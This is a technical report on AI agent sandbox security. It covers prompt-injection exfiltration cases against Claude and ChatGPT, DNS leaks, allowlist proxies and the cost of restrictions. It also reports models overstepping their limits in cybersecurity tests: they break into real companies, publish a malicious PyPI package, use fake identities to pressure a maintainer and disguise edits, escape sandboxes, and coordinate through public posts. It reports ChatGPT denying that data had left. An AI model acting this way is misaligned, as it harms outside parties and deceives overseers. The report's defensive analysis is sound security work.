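Docker warns in its sandbox documentation that allowing a domain as broad as github.com permits access to everything on it, including what users post, and that agents could use it to exfiltrate data. Anthropic gives a similar warning for Claude Code and makes users responsible for allowing only trusted domains. Data can still leak through a domain run by a trusted company, because anyone can become its customer. The Shai-Hulud worm, for example, published stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories.

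Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggests treating an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a destination filter. An operator who approves a host also approves every function the sandbox can reach there, including those the agent doesn't need. Reviewers therefore have to check what the sandbox can do at each destination.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Does it accept uploads? | Everything the host offers. A registry approved for downloads may also accept new packages. |
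| Under whose account? | Whether a request can use any customer's credential or only the operator's own. |
| Can outsiders read the result? | Whether the agent can make an upload public, and whether other customers can read the same storage. |
| Can it forward requests? | Whether the service fetches addresses that the client supplies, which would give the agent indirect access to other hosts. |
| Does the request itself carry information to someone else? | Who receives the names and addresses that the agent asks for. |

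The answers have to be read together. The risk is modest if a service accepts uploads only to the operator's own private account. But if it accepts any customer's credential, an attacker can receive files in their own private account without making anything public. The answers can also change after the review. Anthropic points out that a remote tool's provider can change what the tool does at any time after a user approves it.

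### Files sent to another customer's account

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which can run code in a sandbox. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that the sandbox's default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to the package services and also to the address through which programs use Anthropic's models. Any customer can upload files to that address, and the files go to the account whose key comes with the request.

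In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded part of the user's chat history to an account that Rehberger controlled. Claude had refused many earlier versions of the instructions, which made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour because it considered the problem a model safety issue, outside the scope of its security program. Five days later it confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. Rehberger had argued that the fault was in the default network settings, and suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

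The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork send a user's loan papers to another Anthropic account. The user did not have to approve anything. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also succeeded with Opus 4.5, which resists such instructions better.

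By May 2026 Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Cowork much as Rehberger had suggested. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's models and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token, so a stranger's key no longer works. It also blocks request options that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic placed the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. The allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written was the part that failed, while the virtual machine had worked as designed.

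*NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Lasso found several ways to take data out of two NVIDIA agent environments using trusted tools and approved connections.

### Name lookups in sandboxes described as closed

Before a program can connect to a host by name, it needs the host's numerical address, which it gets from a worldwide network of servers called the Domain Name System (DNS). If the nearest server doesn't have the address, it passes the request on until the request reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner learns which name was requested and decides what to send back. A sandbox that allows these lookups can therefore leave a path to the outside in both directions, even if it blocks every ordinary connection.

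OpenAI described ChatGPT's code sandbox as unable to make direct outbound requests. Ordinary connection attempts did fail, but domain name lookups still worked, and data could leave through them. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated this with a customized version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the patient's name and the model's medical assessment reached the researchers' server. The researchers could also use the lookups to run commands in the sandbox.

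ChatGPT normally asks for approval before it sends data to an outside service. It did not ask here and, when questioned, denied that the data had gone anywhere. Check Point Research explains that the model assumed the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on February 20, 2026.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for customers' agents, had a similar flaw. Amazon had advertised its "Sandbox" mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS lookups of public domain names still worked, and that BeyondTrust researchers used them to control the sandbox from outside and retrieve files from cloud storage.

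How much an attacker could take depended on the permissions the customer had given the sandbox. A default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the storage and secrets in a customer's account, far more than a sandbox for running code needs. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* also found that Sandbox mode was not enough to protect the role's credentials from abuse.

AWS took seven and a half months to close the path after BeyondTrust reported it on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but soon withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS blocked the path on April 15. AWS said it had left lookups on because Sandbox mode needs them to reach S3, AWS's storage service, which the mode permits by design.

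Before the fix, AWS had referred customers who wanted full control to another mode, in which they run the sandbox inside their own private network. Gębala tested that mode on April 26 and reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that DNS lookups still got out unless the customer had also set up a DNS firewall. BeyondTrust's instructions for the private network include such a firewall, but a customer who only changes the mode would not have one.

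### Data passed through ChatGPT's package server

A service inside the provider's own network can also pass one customer's data to another. In September 2026 Check Point disclosed that different customers' ChatGPT code sandboxes fetched packages through the same internal Artifactory server. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), every sandbox could attach metadata to items on that server and read what others had attached.

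An attacker could use this to give tasks to another customer's session, once that customer had pasted a malicious prompt, opened a prepared conversation or used a prepared version of ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the victim's session retrieved email from a connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. The victim had asked an ordinary question and received an ordinary reply. The only visible sign was a label beside the reply, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the data.

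TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point called the flaw a "coerced insider" because the attacker persuades an agent that already has access. OpenAI confirmed it had taken the server out of service. According to medianet, Check Point traces this flaw and the Hugging Face breach to one shared internal service. If that is right, the arrangement that let research agents leave messages for one another also connected ChatGPT customers' accounts.

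### What encryption hides from a filter

Encryption makes these transfers hard to recognize from outside. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending data to an attacker both appear to the operating system as a connection to some address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. A network filter can often read the host name as well, but it cannot determine whether the client is downloading or uploading, which path or account it is using, or what it is sending.

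On a shared host, a permitted request and a forbidden one have the same address and host name, and differ only in the encrypted part. The host name may also be unreliable. Anthropic notes in its deployment guide that its sandbox proxy by default accepts the host name the client supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host that isn't on the approved list. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects requests.

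AgentBouncer includes such a proxy. The proxy gives a language model the full request and the agent's task, and the model decides whether the request is necessary and safe. AgentBouncer checks file access and program launches in the same way. In tests with 340 attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 99.41% to 10.59%, while the agent completed about as many normal tasks as before. The attacks also included deleting files and other damage, so these figures do not measure exfiltration alone. On average, the checks added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to each task.

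### Misdirected agents and agents that look for a route

In the published attacks on Claude and ChatGPT, an attacker's instructions misdirected the agent, whereas OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looked for a way out without such instructions. Both kinds of agent may use the same approved destination, but some defences work only against misdirection.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in documents, and can scan documents and tool results before the model reads them. Anthropic reports that on one public benchmark, such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Users can also disconnect services the agent doesn't need, or require approval for each action in a connected app, though approval did not protect ChatGPT's users from the name lookups.

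These defences become much weaker when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access would have helped, because Claude had no reason to treat its user's request as suspicious.

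Scanning for hostile text is also useless against an agent that looks for a route by itself, because there is no such text to find. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and writes that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Training can make this less common, and a separate check can review actions before they run. The check in Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of actions that overstep the agent's task.

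Network and credential restrictions help in both cases, but they have to be more complete for an agent that keeps searching. An instruction hidden in a document usually depends on one route and fails if that route is closed. An agent that seeks a route can try another, as one of OpenAI's did on July 9, and may also attack the restriction itself. Anthropic says only two of the six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine would still hold if the agent gained full control inside it. A check that runs inside the machine, like the one on session tokens, is therefore better suited to a misdirected agent.

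The AgentBouncer results don't establish how well its method works against an agent that looks for a forbidden route itself, because someone else had planted the harmful command or code in all 340 attacks. Its model also reads the agent's explanation for each command, and an agent trying to use such a route could give a misleading one.

### Which remedies would have helped

No single remedy would have stopped all the published cases.

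| Remedy | Files sent to another Anthropic account | Name lookups | ChatGPT's shared package server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrets in the sandbox | Protects keys but not the user's files | Protects keys but not the conversation | Little help, since the victim's session used its own access to Gmail |
| Uploads refused | Only if the rule covers all requests to the model provider | No | Yes, if the rule covers metadata |
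| Account pinned | Yes | No | Only if each account also has separate storage |
| Lookups restricted | No | Yes | No |

**Credentials outside the sandbox.** Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is one of the most dependable measures, because an agent cannot leak a key it never had, whatever its reason for trying. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed in *Caught in the Hook* that malicious settings in a project could steal the Anthropic key of a developer who opened it in Claude Code. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine gets only a session token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

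If a task requires a login, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the real credential to approved requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web does this for GitHub. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks that credential and what the agent is trying to do, for example whether it is pushing code to the permitted branch. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

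The proxy has to check more than the host name. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to use a GitHub token only with GitHub's API, but publishes private code there as a public snippet. Zhao's system therefore ties each secret to certain actions and paths as well as to a host. It also scans outgoing requests for known secrets and for text formatted like a key. This scan would probably miss ordinary source code, or a summary like the medical assessment in Check Point's demonstration.

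Zhao tested the system with ten attempts to send a token to unapproved hosts and ten attempts to misuse secrets, mostly at approved hosts. The system blocked all 20. A simpler sandbox with network access blocked none. With network access turned off, that sandbox also blocked all 20, but the agent could no longer install packages. Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so the results show that the parts work as intended, but not how well they would stop someone else's attacks.

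The limited credential inside the sandbox can also reveal information. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* found that in Anthropic's hosted agent service, as of April 2026, any process in the sandbox could read the token for the outbound proxy. The token contained information about the customer's organization and the list of permitted hosts. Operators should put as little as possible in such tokens.

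Installing packages requires only downloads, so an operator can refuse uploads to a registry with little disruption. An operator cannot do the same for a model provider, because every prompt is an upload. Blocking only file uploads would not have been enough in the claude.ai case, because Embrace The Red had first considered sending the data in ordinary messages to a model.

**Pinning the account** is the right remedy for services that must accept data, such as model providers. It requires a proxy that can read the requests, and operators have to configure that proxy for the way each service identifies its customers. An agent can still publish data under the operator's own account unless the credential lacks permission to make things public or the proxy blocks the functions that do so.

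**Restricting name lookups.** If a sandbox sends all its web traffic through a proxy, the proxy can look up outside names for it. Zhao's macOS sandbox allows connections only to the proxy, so it also blocks the system's lookup service. If programs in the sandbox need lookups, the operator can permit only the names they require. Blocking known malicious domains is weaker, because an attacker can register a new one. AWS's withdrawn fix suggests that operators should test their normal workloads before restricting lookups.

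**Limits on volume.** A cap on outgoing data would rarely interfere with package installation, which downloads far more than it uploads. A cap could slow the theft of a large code repository and alert staff to it, but an access key is short enough to fit under any practical limit. A cap is also harder to set for traffic to a model provider, since a coding agent may legitimately send large parts of a project there.

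## Agents that publish to public registries and projects

When an agent publishes a package, people with no connection to the operator may run the agent's code, whereas sending files to a stranger's account exposes data belonging to the operator or its users.

### How publishing differs from downloading

To publish to a public registry, an agent needs an account or an access token. It uploads a file under a package name, and the registry then offers that file to everyone. Anyone who installs the package runs the agent's code on their own machine, with their own permissions. The operator cannot recall those copies and usually doesn't know who has them. A malicious download, by contrast, runs inside the sandbox, which the operator can delete afterwards.

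In public code projects, by contrast, a maintainer normally has to review and accept an outsider's change before it reaches users. This protects the project only if the maintainer notices a problem in the change.

### Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began two days after OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

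All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt didn't limit where the model could look for the text. The models ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products.

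The first review missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, adds a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to abandon the task, then broke into an unrelated party's machine | It used up its token budget |
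| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took credentials and user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after its own shut down, then broke into real systems | It recognized a real company and stopped |

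### One hour on PyPI

During its exercise, Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published malicious code under that name, the company's machines would install it, much as in dependency confusion. Anthropic considers it plausible that this was the intended solution, which would have been harmless on a sealed practice network.

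Mythos 5 settled on the plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish until around action 1,400. It spent much of the time in between trying to meet the requirements for a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to get past them.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own access credentials while installing the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The model had not chosen this company as a target and had no information about it when it uploaded the package.

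PyPI's automated security systems removed the package. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious one when its session ended.

The damage was limited partly because ordinary developers had no reason to install a package named only in a fictional company's documents. A malicious package with a familiar name can reach far more machines within hours, as the hijacked versions of LiteLLM did.

### How Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence

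Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. When scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

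To test whether the model could have interpreted the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, individually and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified signs of a real system for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, changing the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But they had no clear effect on its actions, and it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays. It gave up the original upload route only when the tool output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for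 a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

A reminder that only the named systems were in scope became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

### How the other two models differed

Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that it had reached a real company, but that did not make it stop. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, evidence that the company had existed for years did not change the model's behavior. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit prohibition in the user's message cut the share to zero.

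The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into several systems before it came across a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers replayed the moment when it stopped, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

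The same model readily gave up when it had an approved way to do so. In another set of replays, researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When replayed from the point where its target shut down, the model ended the task within four turns every time.

### Operational failure or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models were told in the prompt that the test environment had no internet connection, but it did have one. Anthropic argued that the models had therefore, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

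The September assessment revised this view. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It now identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done.

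The replays support the September view for Mythos 5. If an honest mistake had caused its behavior, evidence against the mistake should have changed what it did, but that evidence mostly changed only what it said. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, because clear information about permission did change its actions. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened without the operational failure to isolate the environments as planned.

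### Malicious code sent to a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organization that tests AI models, discovered a similar incident two days before Anthropic's disclosure. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

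In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human caution rather than a technical barrier.

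One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a private package server, but agents can do this on any public site that accepts posts.

The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found that the instructions in some runs had wrongly led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. That explains only part of the behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

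### What the replays found

On October 23, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers resumed the GitHub run from just before the model submitted its code, using a simulator with no internet connection. They added as many as 16 statements to the summary that the model relied on as its record of earlier work. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.

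Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of statements. When the researchers asked it directly under the same conditions, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human developers keep such files.

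The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
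| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The low rates may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where publishing is easy. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. The newer Claude models often suspected an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models have become safer or just better at recognizing tests.

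The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may act differently on the real internet.

Anthropic ran similar simulations, which included publishing malicious packages. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of them, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rates are far higher than in UK AISI's tests, although the two sets of tests used different scenarios and counted different actions. The newer models did better than Mythos 5 in both sets, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a newer model would attack a real project.

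### Open paths and paths opened through a flaw

Anthropic's tests had an internet connection by mistake, and UK AISI's had one on purpose. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in a package server. A check before the first run can reveal a connection that someone left open, and closing it requires no software update. The same check might miss an unknown vulnerability, because that route doesn't work until an agent exploits it.

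An agent that exploits a vulnerability to get out has shown that it will break through a barrier, while one that leaves by an open path has not. This is weak reassurance, though. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 was also the model most willing to leave its sandbox when a task could not be completed inside it.

An agent that can reach a registry's sign-up and upload services can publish there whether a configuration error or a software flaw gave it the connection, so the difference hardly matters to strangers on the internet.

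### What registries can do

Automated scanning limited the harm in the PyPI case, but only after the package was published. The package was available for about an hour, and the machines that ran it were the scanners. Security companies that test packages this way should keep credentials out of the test environment, because these tests deliberately run unknown code.

**Quarantine** blocks installation of a suspicious package while someone examines it. PyPI has had this option since 2024. Registry staff can act quickly on an uncertain report because they can restore the package if the report was wrong. A registry could also hold every new package until a scan has finished, but this would delay thousands of legitimate releases a day.

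Users can impose their own delay with package managers such as pnpm, which can refuse any version less than a chosen number of days old. A one-day delay would have kept the Mythos 5 package off any machine that enforced it. A delay does not help the security companies, which have to look at new packages first.

**Stronger identity checks on publishers** mainly protect existing packages. PyPI requires two-factor authentication from everyone who publishes, and lets projects publish from a particular build job without a stored password or token. npm has recently placed restrictions on changed accounts. These measures make it harder to hijack a trusted package name, but they do little against an agent that opens its own account and publishes under an unused name, because the agent is the account's legitimate owner.

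Checks at sign-up address this case more directly. They slowed Mythos 5 considerably, and similar obstacles were a main reason some models gave up in UK AISI's simulations. But Mythos 5 eventually got an account, and an agent that can work for many hours loses little by trying again. Registries could require proof of a real person's identity, but this would also deter volunteers, who publish much of the software that people use.

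### What operators can do

An operator can prevent unwanted publishing more easily than a registry can, because most agents never need to publish anything. The operator can block uploads at the network boundary and keep publishing tokens out of the sandbox. For PyPI, a strict list of allowed host names helps, because uploads go to a different host from the two needed for installation. npm uses the same host for uploads and downloads, so the operator needs a filter that distinguishes between them.

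Besides refusing uploads to the registry, operators should block sign-up pages and any service the task does not require, because an agent may be able to open accounts elsewhere. UK AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, but allowing only downloads from chosen sources would have met most of that need. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity tests.

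Some agents have to release software or propose changes to public projects. The agent can prepare the release or change, and a person who has read it can publish it from outside the sandbox.

It also helps if operators tell the agent which systems are in scope and give it an approved way to abandon an impossible task. The internal research model used this option whenever its target had just failed. Operators should not depend on such instructions, because a scope reminder's effect on Mythos 5 faded within three turns. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

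## Allowlists and filtering proxies

A filter can stop an agent from uploading data to an approved host only if it can distinguish uploads from downloads. The filters that operators use for agent sandboxes differ mainly in how much of each request they can inspect.

### What each filter sees of one download

To download a package from PyPI, pip looks it up and then requests the archive from PyPI's download host, files.pythonhosted.org. The request includes a path, which identifies the file, and a method, which specifies the kind of operation. GET fetches data, while POST and PUT normally send it.

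| Filter | What it sees of this download | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | A numerical address and port 443 | Other addresses, but not other sites at the same address |
| Host-name filter | Also the name files.pythonhosted.org | Other hosts |
| Decrypting proxy that reads method and path | Also that this is a GET request, and for which file | Uploads, and packages or versions that are not on a list |
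| Decrypting proxy that also reads the body | Nothing more, since a download request normally has no body | Uploads with particular content |

Clients normally send the host name unencrypted when they open a connection, so a host-name filter can read it without decrypting anything. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for running code, filters by host name and offers address rules as a fallback for older systems.

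With a decrypting proxy, pip's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request, checks it against the rules and passes it to PyPI over a second encrypted connection. Because the proxy impersonates PyPI, pip will reject the connection unless the operator has installed the proxy's own certificate in the sandbox.

Reading request bodies is useful for services that have to accept data, such as model providers. For a registry that the agent only reads from, checking the method and path is usually enough. All of these filters let a malicious package through if it comes from an approved host, unless the path rules list the permitted packages and versions. A decrypting proxy could also scan each package before passing it to the agent, but it would miss some malware, as the registries' own scanners do.

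### A policy that permits one registry

With a proxy that reads methods and paths, an operator can permit installation from PyPI in three rules:

1. Allow GET and HEAD requests to pypi.org for paths under /simple/, where the index pages are.
2. Allow GET and HEAD requests to files.pythonhosted.org for paths under /packages/, where the archives are.
3. Refuse everything else, including any connection that does not go through the proxy.

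HEAD asks for information about a file without fetching it.

npm uses the same host for downloading and publishing packages, so the proxy blocks publishing mainly by restricting HTTP methods. If a package's install script downloads a program from GitHub, the operator can allow only that program's path instead of all of github.com.

### What the main products permit by default

Few products have a default policy this narrow. The three below run agents on the vendor's machines and come with long allowlists of package hosts.

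| Product | During setup | While the agent works | Some package hosts on the preset list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | The same access as the agent | The preset list | npm, PyPI, RubyGems, crates.io, Maven, Docker Hub |
| OpenAI Codex cloud | The whole internet | Nothing, unless the user turns access on | npm, PyPI, RubyGems, crates.io, Maven, Docker Hub |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | No firewall | The preset list | npm, PyPI, Conda, Packagist, CPAN, Docker Hub |

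Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels of network access for Claude Code on the web: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. Trusted is the default and permits a long list of package registries, code hosts and cloud services. The user's setup script runs before Claude starts but under the same level, so choosing None to isolate the agent also prevents the script from installing anything. Connectors to outside tools bypass the list by going through Anthropic's servers, and GitHub operations bypass it through a separate proxy.

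Codex gives setup scripts full internet access but starts the agent with none, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Users who turn access on for the agent can choose a preset list of about 70 domains called "Common dependencies", write their own list, or permit all domains. They can also restrict requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks most uploads even to permitted hosts.

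The strict default for the Codex agent does not protect the setup phase, when the whole internet is open and any secrets the user has configured are available. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, but a malicious package installed during setup could run its install script while they are still present. Users can reduce this risk by installing only locked versions and turning install scripts off.

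Copilot's firewall has a similar gap. GitHub states that it covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, not setup steps or connected tool servers. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it is not a complete security solution. The firewall's rules can name either a domain or a web address with a path, so a company can allow one project on a package server without allowing the rest. A domain rule in Copilot includes every subdomain, whereas Claude Code on the web matches the exact name unless the user adds a wildcard.

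The preset lists contain much more than registries. Anthropic's list includes wildcards for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where any customer can rent storage. It also includes several monitoring services, which are designed to receive data. OpenAI's list includes google.com, azure.com and github.com. A user who needs only one registry can write a much shorter list in either product.

Other products set different limits on network access. Kiro's web agent has three levels, from the few connections the sandbox needs to the open internet (Kiro's *Internet Access*). GitHub's agentic workflows, which are separate from Copilot's cloud agent, permit only basic infrastructure by default, and the user adds package ecosystems by name (GitHub's *Network Permissions*). NVIDIA's NemoClaw blocks unlisted destinations and prompts the operator about each one as it comes up (NVIDIA's *Network Policies*).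 When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic says that users of one of its products, which has a local filtering proxy, can turn off every group of permitted hosts except package management.

### What restrictions cost 12 coding agents

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much worse coding agents work under restrictions of this kind. They ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which agents solve technical problems at a command line. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

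- **Control:** the agent had administrator rights in its sandbox and could reach the whole internet.
- **Non-root:** the agent worked as an ordinary user, and nothing else changed.
- **Strictest:** the agent also had a network allowlist, could write only to a few folders and had no way to gain further privileges.

The allowlist had 205 domains, adapted from the default list of Claude Code on the web. The researchers added only the address that each agent's own software needed, and chose not to fit the list to the tasks. The benchmark's reference solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which stayed blocked.

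All traffic had to go through a proxy that the agent could not reconfigure. The proxy refused connections to private addresses and cloud metadata services. Even when a name was permitted, the proxy looked up its address and checked that the address was not forbidden.

Before every run, automatic probes tested the sandbox. Some checked that each forbidden operation failed, and others tried to get around the restrictions, for example by starting further processes or connecting directly to an IP address. The rest checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and created a new one, so no agent worked under a partly enforced policy.

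The table gives the share of runs that succeeded and the change in cost between the control and the strictest policy.

| Model | Control | Non-root | Strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
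| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |

Every model did worse and cost more under the strictest policy, which made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, most of the loss in success came from removing administrator rights, before any network rule applied. That change lowered the average success rate from 72.5% to 66.9%. The strictest policy, which added the allowlist and other restrictions, lowered it further to 65.1%. The study cannot separate the effects of these added restrictions because it introduced them all at once.

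Of the seven impossible tasks, only one failed because of the network alone. It required a particular file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist. The other six required agents to write to protected folders.

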